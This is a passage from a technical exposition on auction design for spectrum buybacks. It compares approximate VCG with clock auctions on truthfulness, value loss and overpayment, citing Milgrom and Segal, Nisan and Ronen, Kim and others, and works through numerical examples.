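Milgrom and Segal calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals moves a price by 20 times an average station's value. To get a price right to within a tenth of an average station's value, the buyer would need each total to within about one part in 20,000. The errors would cancel if both runs of the solver missed the same improvements, but nothing guarantees that they will.

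The errors also add up across winners. Suppose each optimisation can be off by $\varepsilon$. A price depends on two optimisations, so it can be off by $2\varepsilon$, and the buyer knows the total cost only to within

$$2 \times (\text{number of winners}) \times \varepsilon.$$

With 175 winners and an $\varepsilon$ of just a tenth of an average station's value, that comes to 35 average station values. An error in the allocation problem enters every winner's price, so there is no reason to expect it to average out. For this reason, Newman and colleagues would not use approximate VCG results even as a benchmark. They cut the map down to 218 stations around New York, where they could solve every problem exactly.

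A price that is too low by 20 station values will often be negative, which would mean charging an owner for giving up its station. If the buyer promised never to pay a winner less than its bid, the winner's own bid would set its price whenever that promise took effect, and owners would have a reason to bid high.

### Why approximate VCG is no longer truthful

Even if sellers tolerated erratic prices, bidding honestly would no longer be their best strategy. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) studies the effects of keeping the VCG payment formula but replacing the exact optimisation with another algorithm.

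Write $H_i$ for the first term of the VCG price, the cost of managing without a winning seller $i$, which doesn't depend on $i$'s own bid. If $i$'s true value is $v_i$ and the buyer chooses the set $A$, the seller's profit is

$$H_i - \Big( v_i + \sum_{j \in A,\, j \neq i} b_j \Big).$$

The bracket is the total cost of the chosen set, with $i$ counted at its true value, so each seller profits when the buyer finds a cheap set. If the algorithm always finds the cheapest set for the bids it receives, no seller can do better than to bid its true value. But if it sometimes misses the cheapest set, a seller may be able to lead it to that set by misreporting its value.

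If the three stations are instead worth 6 (North), 7 (South) and 10 (Centre), buying Centre loses the least value, 10. A greedy rule puts the highest bidder on air, then the next highest that still fits, and so on. With honest bids, it puts Centre on air and buys North and South, for a value loss of 13. If the buyer could not buy North, it would have to buy Centre, for a loss of 10, so the VCG formula pays North 10 − 7 = 3 for a station worth 6. By the same reasoning, South receives 10 − 6 = 4 for a station worth 7.

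North would do better to bid 11. The greedy rule then puts North on air first, South fits beside it, and the buyer buys Centre. North breaks even instead of losing 3. The false bid also leads to the right purchase, but the buyer pays Centre 11 + 7 = 18, compared with 13 under exact VCG with honest bids.

Bidding 11 isn't always best for North either. If South had bid 3, North would have received 10 − 3 = 7 by bidding honestly, for a profit of 1, and bidding 11 would have lost that profit. North's best bid depends on South's sealed bid, and neither station has a dominant strategy any more.

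Nisan and Ronen give the example of a single-item sale in which the algorithm mistakenly picks the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at \$2 million, Bob at \$1.7 million and Carol at \$1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays \$1 million. Alice therefore wants to bid just below Bob, Bob then wants to bid lower still, and in some natural situations Carol ends up with the item.

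They also show that better heuristics will not generally help. For a broad class of problems in which a buyer must get a job done at the lowest total cost, they prove that an algorithm used in the VCG formula can be truthful only if it is either exactly optimal or, on some inputs, arbitrarily far from optimal. The three stations illustrate the proof. The greedy rule bought North and South when it should have bought Centre. If raising North's bid ever made the algorithm switch to Centre, North would gain by overbidding, as it did above. So a truthful algorithm that made the same choice would have to keep buying North and South however high their bids rose, even at a million each, with Centre available for 10.

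The theorem assumes that costs have no upper limit. The FCC capped its offers, and Nisan and Ronen left open whether their parallel theorem for sales still holds with a cap. However, the example with the greedy rule needs no bid above 11, so a cap alone is no protection.

The buyer can reduce computation and keep VCG truthful by fixing a short list of feasible sets before seeing any bids, then optimising exactly over that list. This is ordinary VCG with fewer options, so sellers have no optimisation error to correct by misreporting their costs. However, every set on the list may be very expensive while a cheap one lies outside it.

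Nisan and Ronen propose another solution, the second chance mechanism. Along with its bid, each seller may submit an appeal, a rule for altering the bids before they go into the algorithm. The buyer runs the algorithm on both the real bids and the altered ones, and keeps whichever result is best when judged by the real bids. North could bid 6 honestly and ask the buyer to try 11, which would lead the algorithm to the cheaper set. A seller who knows of a useful lie can submit it as an appeal and lose nothing by being honest. This covers only the lies a seller can think of, though, and the owner of a single television station can't be expected to know the weak points of a national optimisation.

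### Why a time-out does no such damage

Combining the greedy rule in the example with the VCG formula breaks truthfulness because the formula no longer gives each winner its threshold price. North would still have won under the greedy rule with any bid below 10, so its threshold price is 10, not 3. A clock auction with equal scores pays this threshold price. Centre exits when the clock reaches 10, and North and South freeze at 10 each. The buyer still chooses the wrong stations, but each owner makes a profit and none can gain by lying.

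Paying threshold prices may not make an auction truthful if the solver stops at a time limit. Milgrom and Segal note that a truthful sealed-bid auction needs a monotonic rule, which means that a seller who wins with some bid would also win with any lower one. The greedy rule is monotonic, but a solver cut off after an hour may not be, because a lower bid can change its search and lead to a plan that leaves the seller out.

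The checker in a clock auction can be just as erratic without causing this effect, because it doesn't use an active seller's bid.

In the earlier clock auction, North, South and Centre had values of 3, 4 and 10, Centre had a score of 2, and the buyer paid 5 each for North and South. Suppose the checker instead times out on Centre just after Centre accepts 14. Centre's price freezes at 14, and South and North exit as the clock falls past 4 and 3. The buyer pays 14 instead of 10 and the value loss is 10 instead of 7, but no owner would have done better with a different strategy.

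In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman and colleagues used simulation to measure the cost of such time-outs, which they found hard to work out in theory because a station bought by mistake also changes which others fit later.

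## How much value can a clock auction lose?

Even when the feasibility checker never times out, a clock auction can buy from the wrong sellers, as it did in the six-station example when B was worth 70 instead of 50. Under some buyer constraints, the auction always keeps the value loss as small as possible, while under others the loss can be many times that minimum.

### When the auction loses nothing

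Suppose a company wants to connect four towns, W, X, Y and Z, by buying cables. Five owners each have one cable, and any set of cables that connects all four towns will do. The owners' values are 9 for WX, 8 for WY, 7 for XY, 6 for YZ and 4 for ZW, and all scores are 1.

WX exits when the clock reaches 9. The only remaining cable to X is then XY, so XY freezes at 9. WY exits at 8. The remaining cables connect the towns in a single line, so YZ and ZW freeze at 8. The company buys three cables worth 17 to their owners and pays 25. No cheaper set connects the towns, and VCG would have bought the same cables at the same prices.

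The clock finds the cheapest set here whatever the owners' values are, because the sets of cables the company can do without form a structure called a matroid. Call a set of sellers releasable if the buyer can do without all of them at once. Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Deferred Acceptance Auctions Without Optimization*, give three conditions for a matroid:

- Any part of a releasable set is releasable.
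- The empty set is releasable.
- If one releasable set has more members than another, some member of the larger set can join the smaller one, and the result is still releasable.

The last condition, augmentation, matters most. For example, the company can do without WX and YZ together, and it can do without ZW alone. Giving up YZ as well as ZW would cut off Z, but the company can give up WX as well as ZW.

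The clock then makes no mistakes, which can be shown by comparing the sellers it releases with those released by any rival plan, both listed from most to least valuable. Suppose the rival's fifth seller is worth more than the clock's fifth. The rival's first five sellers outnumber the clock's first four, so the clock could have released one of those five along with its first four. That seller is worth more than the clock's fifth, so the falling price would have reached it earlier. The same argument works at every position, so each seller on the clock's list is worth at least as much as the rival's seller in the same position. The rival's list can't be longer either, because the clock stops only when it can release nobody else.

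Milgrom and Segal cite a classical result that the converse also holds, so with equal scores and a perfect checker, the auction finds the cheapest set for all possible values only if the releasable sets form a matroid. The releasable sets for the three stations in a row don't form a matroid, because Centre is releasable, and so are North and South together, but neither North nor South can be added to Centre.

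In a matroid, all releasable sets that nobody else can join have the same number of members. According to Milgrom and Segal, this isn't even approximately true of the television purchase, because the FCC had to choose between buying many stations with small coverage areas and buying fewer stations with large ones.

### Why complements defeat the clock

Sellers are substitutes if a rise in one seller's bid never makes the buyer drop another seller. If the owner of ZW bid 10 instead of 4, the company would replace ZW with WY and still buy XY and YZ. In the example of stations in a row, North and South are complements. With bids of 3 from North, 4 from South and 10 from Centre, the regulator buys North and South. If North raises its bid to 7, the regulator switches to Centre and drops South, even though South's bid hasn't changed.

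A clock auction permanently releases sellers while other sellers' offers are still falling. With substitutes this is safe, because a seller that is too expensive now will still be too expensive when the others become cheaper. With complements, the buyer may later wish it had kept a seller it released.

Milgrom and Segal's Proposition 6 makes this precise. It covers any rule that picks the set of sellers $A$ that maximises

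$$F(A) - \sum_{i \in A} \gamma_i(v_i),$$

where $F(A)$ is the buyer's benefit from the set (minus infinity if the set is infeasible), $v_i$ is seller $i$'s value, and each $\gamma_i$ is a continuous function that never falls as $v_i$ rises. Setting $\gamma_i(v_i) = v_i$ gives the rule that minimises value loss, and using virtual costs gives the rule that minimises the expected payment. Suppose that a clock auction can carry out the rule for every finite list of possible values. Milgrom and Segal prove that, ties aside, the sellers must then be substitutes under that rule.

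A clock auction can still handle complements roughly. For example, it can ensure the buyer gets both of two sellers or neither by cutting one seller's offer to zero when the other exits. But it can't do this optimally for all values.

A version of the three stations shows why. Suppose North and South are each worth either 1 or 8, and everyone knows that Centre is worth 10. The regulator should buy North and South unless both are worth 8. It can start by lowering one of three offers:

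- If it lowers North's offer below 8 and North exits, it has to buy Centre for a loss of 10. But South may be worth only 1, in which case buying North and South would have lost 9.
- Lowering South's offer below 8 carries the same risk.
- If it lowers Centre's offer below 10, Centre exits and it has to buy North and South. But both may be worth 8, for a loss of 16 instead of 10.

Whatever the pricing rule, the regulator's first move could lose a seller it needs. More computing power wouldn't help, since anyone can solve this problem by hand once the values are known. The regulator doesn't know the values, and in a clock auction it can learn about them only by taking that risk. VCG avoids the risk by collecting all the values before it releases any seller.

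### Sellers of different sizes

In some purchases, the released sellers must fit into a limited space, and each has a known size. Choosing the most valuable set that fits is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but a clock auction that sets each seller's score equal to its size approximates the solution by Dantzig's value-per-size rule.

Suppose there are 10 units of room for sellers who exit the auction. Seller A has size 6 and is worth 30, or 5 per unit. B and C each have size 5 and are worth 20, or 4 per unit. A exits when the clock price falls to 5 per unit, which leaves 4 units of room. Neither B nor C fits, so their prices freeze and the buyer takes both. The value loss is 40, compared with 30 if the buyer had taken only A.

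Milgrom and Segal show that the excess value loss is at most the room left when a seller first fails to fit, multiplied by that seller's value per unit. Here the bound is 4 × 4 = 16, and the actual excess is 10. The bound holds because the sellers released before then have the highest values per unit, so no plan can do better than to release them all and fill the remaining room at the next-best rate.

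The seller that fails to fit is larger than the room left, so the bound on the value lost through the mistake is always smaller than that seller's value. This is reassuring if there are many sellers and each is small. But the value loss ratio can still be very large if the smallest possible value loss is much less than one seller's value.

### One station against many

A star of television stations shows how large the ratio can get. There is one channel, and a central station interferes with each of $k$ outer stations, which don't interfere with each other. The regulator therefore has to buy either the central station or all the outer ones. The row of three stations is the case $k = 2$.

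Suppose the centre is worth 1, each of ten outer stations is worth 0.99, and all scores are equal. The centre exits first, at a price of 1, and the regulator has to buy all ten outer stations. This loses 9.9 in value, whereas buying only the centre would have lost 1. As the outer stations' values approach 1, the ratio of the two losses approaches $k$.

With equal scores and a perfect checker, the value loss ratio can't be worse than this, whatever the constraints. When a seller freezes, the buyer can't release that seller along with everyone who has already exited, so the best plan must buy from at least one of them. Every seller who has exited has a station worth at least as much as the frozen seller's. Each station the auction buys is therefore worth no more than the best plan's total value loss, so the value loss ratio is at most the number of stations bought. For a purchase of 175 stations,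 this guarantees only that the ratio is at most 175.

If the regulator instead sets each station's score equal to its number of interference links, the centre's score is 10 and each outer station's is 1. The outer stations exit when the clock price falls to 0.99, but the centre would stay in until 0.1, so the regulator correctly buys the centre.

These scores do badly on other values. If one outer station is worth 0.101 and the other nine are worth 0.0001 each, the 0.101 station exits just before the centre would have. The regulator then has to buy the centre and loses 1, when it could have bought all ten outer stations and lost 0.1019. The ratio is 9.8, and again it can be made arbitrarily close to $k$. This star is also a knapsack problem with capacity 10, where the centre has size 10 and each outer station has size 1. The knapsack bound on the excess loss is 0.9 and the actual excess is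 0.898, so the bound can be almost exact.

Giving the centre a score between 1 and $k$ limits both kinds of mistake. Suppose the centre is worth 1 and has score $w$, and each outer station has score 1. If the centre exits first, each outer station is worth at most $1/w$, so the regulator loses at most $k/w$ when it could have lost 1. If an outer station exits first, that station is worth at least $1/w$, so the regulator loses 1 when it might have lost as little as $1/w$. The loss is therefore at most $k/w$ times the minimum in the first case and $w$ times the minimum in the second. Setting $w = \sqrt{k}$ makes these bounds equal, so the regulator never loses more than $\sqrt{k}$ times the minimum, or about 3.2 times for ten outer stations.

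The FCC's scores included the square root of a station's interference count, which Milgrom and Segal describe as a stand-in for the station's size in the knapsack rule.

No deterministic clock auction can guarantee a ratio below $\sqrt{k}$ on the star, even if it adjusts each offer separately during the auction. Suppose the regulator wants to guarantee a ratio of $r$, and the centre's current offer is $c$. If the regulator lowers an outer station's offer from a level below $c/r$, that station may exit when the centre is worth $c$ and the other outer stations are worth almost nothing. This would break the guarantee, so every outer offer must stay at about $c/r$ or higher. The regulator also can't lower the centre's offer while the outer offers add up to more than $rc$, because the centre may exit when every outer station is worth its full offer. But the outer offers add up to at least $kc/r$,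 which is more than $rc$ whenever $r$ is below $\sqrt{k}$, so the regulator reaches a point where it can't lower any offer without breaking its guarantee.

### What theorems promise a buyer

*Welfare Maximization with Deferred Acceptance Auctions in Reallocation Problems* (Kim, 2015) gives the best-known guarantee for a purchase like the FCC's. The guarantee applies to the total value of the stations that stay on air.

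Kim's auction scores all stations equally and uses a simple checker. The checker looks for a channel where a station would not interfere with any station already there, and it never moves a station once it is placed. The auction therefore never has to solve a computationally hard problem. Kim also assumes that every station can use every available channel and that only stations on the same channel interfere.

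The share of the best possible value that this auction keeps is at least

$$1 - e^{-1/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the pattern of interference. If no station interferes with more than $d$ others, $\alpha = d$. If stations' signals cover circles that interfere when they touch, $\alpha = (2 + \gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the largest radius divided by the smallest. For circles of equal size this gives 9, and Kim notes that a more careful argument brings it down to 5. The auction then keeps at least 18% of the best possible value. If the largest radius is twice the smallest, $\alpha$ is 16 and the guarantee is 6%.

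The proof starts with a single channel. If the auction buys a station that the best plan keeps, it must have put on air an interfering station worth at least as much. With equal circles, one station can interfere with at most five stations that don't interfere with each other. Each station on air can therefore cause at most five such mistakes, so the auction keeps at least a fifth of the best possible value. With $n$ channels, Kim shows that the auction does as well as if it had filled them one at a time. Each new channel closes at least $1/(\alpha n)$ of the remaining gap between the value kept so far and the best possible value, so after $n$ channels at most $e^{-1/\alpha}$ of the gap is left.

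Kim's result replaces a narrower one from an early draft of Milgrom and Segal's paper. Under the earlier result, the auction is nearly optimal if the stations fall into ordered groups, with all the stations in a group interfering with one another and only limited interference between groups.

A second auction of Kim's covers a network operator that buys back access rights so it can serve the remaining firms on a smaller network. When each firm sends data from one point to another, the guaranteed share of value kept is

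$$\left( \frac{e\,C}{C-1}\, m^{1/(C-1)} \right)^{-1},$$

where $m$ is the number of links and $C$ is the capacity of the smallest link, measured so that no firm needs more than 1. With 1,000 links and a capacity of 11, the share is about 17%. It rises towards $1/e$, or 37%, as capacity grows.

Neither guarantee bounds value loss tightly. Suppose, as before, that the stations are worth 100 in all and the best plan buys stations worth 2. An auction that keeps 18% of the possible 98 has a value loss of about 82, which is about 41 times the minimum.

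A coin toss shows the same gap between the two measures. If the regulator tossed a coin on a star to decide whether to buy the centre or the outer stations, it would keep at least half of the best possible value on average. But if the centre is worth 100 and the outer stations are worth 1 in total, the average value loss is 50.5, while the smallest possible loss is 1. There are also guarantees for clock auctions with a fixed budget, as in *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (2021), but they cover the value that the buyer obtains, not what the sellers give up.

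Kim's third auction does have a guarantee on value lost, but it is a sale. The government sells firms the right to leave their contracts early, provided that the remaining firms can still cover every contracted duty. The value lost is what leaving would have been worth to the firms that have to stay. If at most $f$ firms can do any one duty, this loss is at most $f$ times the smallest possible loss.

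In one version of the star problem, a central firm can do all ten duties, and each of ten outer firms can do a different one. Two firms can do each duty, so the value loss is at most twice the minimum, however many outer firms there are. In the purchase, no clock auction can guarantee better than $\sqrt{k}$.

The two auctions differ in whose values the auctioneer learns. In Kim's sale, a firm that drops out of the bidding has to stay in its contract, so its exit reveals how much value is lost. The government can subtract these losses from the central firm's bid. If leaving is worth 1 to the central firm and 0.99 to each outer firm, one outer firm drops out at 0.99. This cuts the central firm's score from 1 to 0.01, so the central firm has to stay next, and the total loss is 1.99 instead of 9.9. In a purchase, the lost value belongs to the winners, and a clock auction doesn't reveal the winners'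 values.

### What theorems promise a seller

Most worst-case research on clock auctions is about sales and how much value they keep, measured as the total value of the buyers served. *The Performance of Deferred-Acceptance Auctions* (Dütting, Gkatzelis and Roughgarden) began this work. *Optimal Deterministic Clock Auctions and Beyond* (Christodoulou, Gkatzelis and Schoepflin, 2022) extended it to a much wider class of constraints, and *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* covers sellers who know something about buyers' values or can choose prices at random. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron and Schoepflin, 2025) covers buyers who may want several items.

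In the table, a factor of 4 means that the auction keeps at least a quarter of the best possible value. "Any constraint" means any constraint under which a seller that can serve a group of buyers can also serve any subset of that group. There are $n$ buyers, and $k$ now stands for the number of groups that the seller can serve but cannot add another buyer to.

| Source | Auction | What is for sale | Guaranteed factor |
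|---|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues | Deterministic clock | $m$ identical items | of order $\log m$ |
| Dütting and colleagues | Deterministic clock | Bundles of up to $d$ items | $4(d-1)$ |
| Dütting and colleagues | Deterministic clock | Bundles from $m$ items | of order $\sqrt{m \log m}$ |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | Deterministic clock | Any constraint | $4 \log n$ |
| Christodoulou and colleagues | Randomised clock | Any constraint | of order $\min(\log n, \sqrt{\log k})$ |
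| *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* | Clock with random prices or known value distributions | Any constraint | of order $\log\log k$ |
| Ron and Schoepflin | Randomised, obviously strategy-proof | Several items, to buyers whose values for them add up | 4 |
| Ron and Schoepflin | Randomised, obviously strategy-proof | Several items, to buyers who want only one | $e \approx 2.72$ |

The logarithms come from a star-shaped conflict, in which one large buyer wants all $m$ items and $m$ small buyers want one each. Suppose the large buyer's value is just over 1, and the small buyers' values are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to $1/m$. As prices rise, the small buyers leave in order, starting with the lowest value. When $c$ of them remain, the seller knows only that each has a value of at least $1/c$, so their values may total no more than 1. A seller who wants to be sure of matching the large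 buyer's value therefore never turns the large buyer away, and ends up turning away all the small buyers, whose values total about $\ln m$. With 1,000 items, the auction achieves a value of about 1 instead of about 7.5.

Dütting and colleagues adjust these values in their proof to defeat sellers who take more risk. They also show that, for any scoring rule, the values can be assigned to the small buyers so that those with the lowest values leave first. No deterministic clock auction can therefore guarantee a factor much better than $\log m$, even with unlimited computing power. By contrast, a simple truthful sealed-bid auction guarantees a factor of 2 here, and more elaborate ones get arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time.

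To achieve a factor of order $\log m$, the seller can rank each small buyer by its value, and the large buyer by its value divided by the number of small buyers remaining. If the large buyer leaves, each remaining small buyer is worth at least an equal share of the large buyer's value, so together they are worth at least as much as the large buyer. In a purchase, the first exit from a star settles the outcome, so the buyer can't learn from a series of exits. With 10,000 outer stations, the best guarantee in a purchase is a factor of 100, while $\ln 10{,}000$ is about 9.

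Simple scores can also fail badly when buyers want different bundles. Suppose items are arranged in a row and each buyer wants two neighbouring ones, with values falling very slightly from left to right. Any score that depends only on value and bundle size removes buyers one at a time from the right until only the first is left, whereas serving every second buyer would keep about half the total value. Dividing each bid by a function of its number of conflicts fixes this case. Dütting and colleagues cite a proof by Sakai and colleagues that one such score guarantees an approximation factor equal to the largest number of conflicts any buyer has. But they also construct cases showing that a wide class of scores based on conflicts and bundle size has poor guarantees in terms of the number of items or the size of the largest bundle.

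Their auction for bundles of up to $d$ items goes through the items instead. For each item, it removes all the bidders who want it except the highest. Each surviving bidder then conflicts with at most two others, and a conflict-based score works well on this simpler problem.

The deterministic auction designed by Christodoulou and colleagues matches the logarithmic limit for a very wide class of constraints. In each round, it uses a solver to find, at least approximately, the group of buyers that would bring in the most revenue at current prices, then decides whose prices to raise based on the result. Finding that group is harder than checking whether one more bidder fits. The guarantee is also weak at the scale of the television auction, since $4 \ln n$ is about 32 with 3,000 bidders.

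Randomising helps because the worst cases are designed to make a known pricing rule perform badly. The randomised auctions choose one ordinary clock auction at random before bidding starts, so honest bidding remains an obviously dominant strategy. Christodoulou and colleagues combine their deterministic auction with one that estimates values from a random sample of buyers.

Knowing the distributions of buyers' values helps too, but a clock auction can still lose value. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* gives an example in which a seller can serve either one buyer worth exactly 1 or a pair of buyers. Each member of the pair is worth 1 with probability 1/3 and 2/5 with probability 2/3, independently of the other. A seller who knew the values would serve buyers worth 58/45, or about 1.29, in total on average. A clock auction can achieve at most 6/5, for example by always serving the pair.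 To find out whether one of the pair is worth 1, the seller has to raise that buyer's price above 2/5. A buyer worth only 2/5 then leaves for good, even when the other is worth 1 and the seller should have served both. The ratio of the two averages is 29/27, so no clock auction can guarantee a smaller loss factor than this, even when the seller knows the distributions.

It is an open question whether a clock auction with known distributions can always achieve some constant factor. Hanrui Zhang's *Clock Auctions* (2025) proves that it can when the seller must choose one of several independent groups and the buyers within each group have independent values from the same distribution. Zhang also proves that finding the best clock auction for given distributions is NP-complete, even when one buyer competes against a single group. This hardness does not come from interference constraints, since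 the seller in that case chooses only between that buyer and the group.

A seller might instead have a prediction of unknown quality. Zhang reports that Gkatzelis and colleagues (2024) designed clock auctions that do much better than the logarithmic factor when the prediction is good and stay within a factor of order $\log n$ when it is bad.

All the clock results in the table assume that each buyer is either served or not. When buyers may want several items, Ron and Schoepflin report that no deterministic obviously strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a factor better than the number of items or the number of bidders, whichever is smaller. Selling everything as one bundle already achieves that factor. The limit holds even when each buyer's values for the items add up, a case in which VCG is easy to compute and finds the optimum.

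Their randomised mechanisms sample some of the bidders, then set a price for each item. This gives the constant factors in the table, though the constant is 400 for buyers who each need a certain number of identical items and keep that number private. They also prove that even a randomised mechanism of this kind can't guarantee more than 87.5% of the best possible value when each buyer's values for the items add up or when each buyer wants only one item.

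None of these theorems covers value loss in a purchase with the FCC's scores. Zhang notes that carefully designed heuristics perform very well in practice, but that it is unclear whether they have any useful worst-case guarantee. The evidence for their performance comes from simulations, where value loss averaged about 5% above the minimum on a map small enough to compute that minimum exactly.

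## Does a clock auction pay sellers more or less than VCG?

Either auction can cost the buyer less, depending on the sellers' values, as the example of three stations in a row shows. As before, there is one channel, Centre interferes with both North and South, and the clock auction gives Centre a score of 2 and the others a score of 1. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Values (North, Centre, South) | VCG buys | Value loss | VCG pays | Clock buys | Value loss | Clock pays |
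|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10, 3 | North, South | 6 | 14 | North, South | 6 | 10 |
| 6, 10, 1 | North, South | 7 | 13 | Centre | 10 | 12 |
| 8, 10, 3 | Centre | 10 | 11 | Centre | 10 | 16 |

In the first row, VCG pays North and South 10 − 3 = 7 each. In the clock auction, Centre exits when the clock reaches 5, and the prices for North and South freeze there, as in the earlier run.

In the second row, VCG pays 10 − 1 = 9 to North and 10 − 6 = 4 to South, a total of 13. In the clock auction, North exits first, when the clock reaches 6. Centre then no longer fits on the channel, so its offer freezes at 2 × 6 = 12, and South exits when the clock reaches 1. The regulator pays 1 less than under VCG but takes a station worth 10 off the air instead of two worth 7 together.

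In the third row, North and South are worth 11 together, so both auctions buy Centre. VCG pays Centre 11, the highest bid at which it would still have won. In the clock auction, North exits at 8, which freezes Centre's offer at 16.

With these scores, the clock auction pays less than VCG whenever both buy the outer stations. It pays Centre's value, $v_C$, while VCG pays $2v_C - v_N - v_S$. VCG's payment is larger because it buys the outer stations only if $v_N + v_S < v_C$. When both auctions buy Centre, VCG pays $v_N + v_S$ and the clock auction pays twice the larger of $v_N$ and $v_S$, which is at least as much. When they buy different stations, either can cost more. If Centre's value is 10 and the outer stations' values are 9 and 0.5, VCG buys the outer stations for 10.5 and the clock auction buys Centre for 18. On a realistic map, which auction costs less depends on the interference pattern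 and the scores, though the FCC's design cost less than VCG in simulations around New York.

### Why VCG pays complements so much

In the first row, the regulator pays 14 under VCG, although Centre's owner would have sold for 10. The regulator and that owner would both gain by abandoning the auction and trading at 12. An outcome is in the core if no group that includes the buyer could do better by trading among themselves, so this outcome is not in the core.

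VCG pays each winner its value plus the amount by which its presence lowers the value loss. Buying North and South instead of Centre saves 4, but only if both sell. VCG therefore adds the full 4 to each winner's payment, for a total of 14 (their combined value of 6, plus 4 each). The total rises when the winners become cheaper, so North and South could raise it by underbidding together.

In sales, the same double counting lowers revenue. Suppose one bidder will pay 10 for a pair of items, and two others will each pay 10 for one of them. VCG gives the items to the two single-item bidders and charges them nothing, because the other bidders' total value is 10 with or without either one. If only one of them had bid, the seller would have received 10. *Ascending Proxy Auctions* lists low revenue, and revenue that falls as bidders join, among the faults of VCG when goods are not substitutes.

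Buyers often face complements. *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* (2025) gives the example of assembled products, where components from rival makers are substitutes but components that have to fit together are complements. It proposes a descending auction in which a seller may also declare a best and final offer, at the risk of losing the sale. If sellers time these offers well, the buyer ends up with the efficient set, but sellers have to think strategically instead of just comparing each offer with their value. Core-selecting auctions, which adjust VCG payments until the outcome is in the core, aren't truthful either. The clock auction is truthful, but it doesn't guarantee the efficient set or a core outcome. In the third row of the table, the regulator pays 16 for Centre when it could have bought North and South for a little over 11.

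### Buying a route

Computer scientists study overpayment under the name "frugality". Their standard problem is buying a route through a network whose links have different owners. Archer and Tardos (2002), in *Frugal path mechanisms*, observed that VCG can pay many times what the route costs its owners, even if another route costs only slightly more.

Suppose two separate routes have ten links each. The links on the first cost their owners 10 each, or 100 in all, and the second route costs 110. VCG buys the first route. Any one of its owners could have asked for 10 more without losing the sale, so each receives 20 and the buyer pays 200. In general, if the cheaper route has $n$ links and costs $c(P)$, and the other costs $c(Q)$, VCG pays

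$$c(P) + n\,\big(c(Q) - c(P)\big).$$

An equivalent case arises in television when two groups of ten stations share one channel and each station interferes with every station in the other group. The regulator then has to buy all of one group or all of the other.

A different truthful auction can't remove this premium. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, prove that every truthful auction for two separate routes can be forced to pay at least

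$$c(P) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\big(c(Q) - c(P)\big),$$

where $n$ is now the number of links in the shorter of the two. This covers clock auctions as well as VCG, and it holds on average for auctions that randomise.

Suppose there are two routes of ten links, and every link costs 10 except one on each route, which costs 20. There are 100 ways to choose the two expensive links, and in each case the auction has to reject one route. There are only 20 links, so some link must be the expensive one on the rejected route in at least five cases. Suppose that link is on the second route. Then the first route beats the second in at least five cases, each with a different expensive link on the first route. If that expensive link's cost drops to 10, the routes cost 100 and 110. The first route still wins, because a winner in a truthful auction can't lose by lowering its bid. Five of its links would also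 have won at 20, so they receive at least 20 each, and the other five receive at least 10 each. The buyer pays at least 150.

### Overpaying compared with what?

A buyer can't expect to pay only what the winners' items are worth to them, so overpayment has to be measured against another benchmark. Early work compared the total payment with the cost of the cheapest feasible set that shares no member with the winning set. *The Price of Truth* (Talwar, 2003) identified the problems in which VCG never overpays by this benchmark. It called them frugoids, and they include all matroids. But sometimes no such alternative set exists. In the earlier example of connecting four towns, the two cables the company didn't buy can't connect the towns on their own.

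Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, in *Beyond VCG*, use a benchmark that avoids this difficulty. They imagine that the buyer takes the cheapest set and its members name their own prices, subject to three conditions:

- Each price covers the seller's value.
- The set is still the cheapest at those prices.
- No member could ask for more without the buyer switching to a set that excludes it.

The benchmark is the lowest total that meets these conditions. For the first row of the table it is 10, because at any higher total the buyer would switch to Centre. VCG pays 14, which is 1.4 times the benchmark. An auction's frugality ratio is the highest such multiple over all possible values.

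Karlin and colleagues prove that VCG's ratio is 1 if and only if the buyer needs a basis of a matroid and no seller is indispensable. A basis is a largest set without redundant members, such as three cables that connect four towns. In that example VCG paid 25 for cables worth 17, and the owners could have demanded the same 25 by naming their own prices. When sellers are substitutes, VCG pays them a profit, but no more than they could have obtained by bargaining with full information.

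On a star with one central station and $k$ outer ones, VCG can pay up to $k$ times the benchmark. For example, if the centre is worth 1 and the outer stations nothing, VCG pays each outer station 1, while the benchmark is 1 in total. A clock auction with equal scores pays the same, but giving the centre a score of $\sqrt{k}$ and the others 1 lowers the worst-case ratio to $\sqrt{k}$. If the centre exits first, each outer station receives the centre's value divided by $\sqrt{k}$, for a total of $\sqrt{k}$ times that value. If an outer station exits first, the centre receives $\sqrt{k}$ times that station's value. The benchmark on a star is the value of the more valuable side, so both payments are at most $\sqrt{k}$ times the benchmark. With 100 outer stations, the worst case is 10 times the benchmark instead of 100.

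The score of $\sqrt{k}$ also gives the best guarantee on value loss for the star. An argument by Karlin and colleagues shows that no truthful auction can have a better payment ratio than $\sqrt{k}$ there. Suppose a truthful auction's payment ratio is $r$. Let the centre bid 1 and all but one of the outer stations bid 0, and let $a$ be the highest bid from the remaining one at which the auction still buys the outer stations. If that station bids slightly more, the auction buys the centre and pays it at least 1. It would pay the centre the same amount even if the centre were worth 0, and the benchmark would then be only about $a$. So $1/a \le r$, which means $a \ge 1/r$. The same holds for every outer station. If all of them are worth 0 and the centre is worth 1, the auction therefore pays them at least $k/r$ in total, against a benchmark of 1. Hence $k/r \le r$, and $r \ge \sqrt{k}$.

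General maps with one channel are harder. The regulator has to buy at least one station from every interfering pair, and computer scientists call such a set of stations a vertex cover. Let $\Delta$ be the largest number of stations that any one station interferes with. *Frugality Ratios And Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Vertex Cover*, by Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, reports that on some maps every truthful auction has a frugality ratio of at least $\Delta/2$. It also gives a truthful sealed-bid auction that runs in polynomial time and never has a ratio above $2\Delta$.

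That auction builds on a method by Bar-Yehuda and Even. For each interfering pair in turn, the method subtracts the smaller remaining bid from both stations' bids, and it buys the stations whose bids reach zero. Each subtraction of $\delta$ accounts for at most $2\delta$ of the value bought, and any feasible set must include one of the two stations and so lose at least $\delta$. The auction's value loss is therefore at most twice the minimum on every map. No clock auction can guarantee this, even on a star with five or more outer stations. Unlike a clock auction, this auction needs the winners' exact bids.

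### In what sense clock prices are competitive

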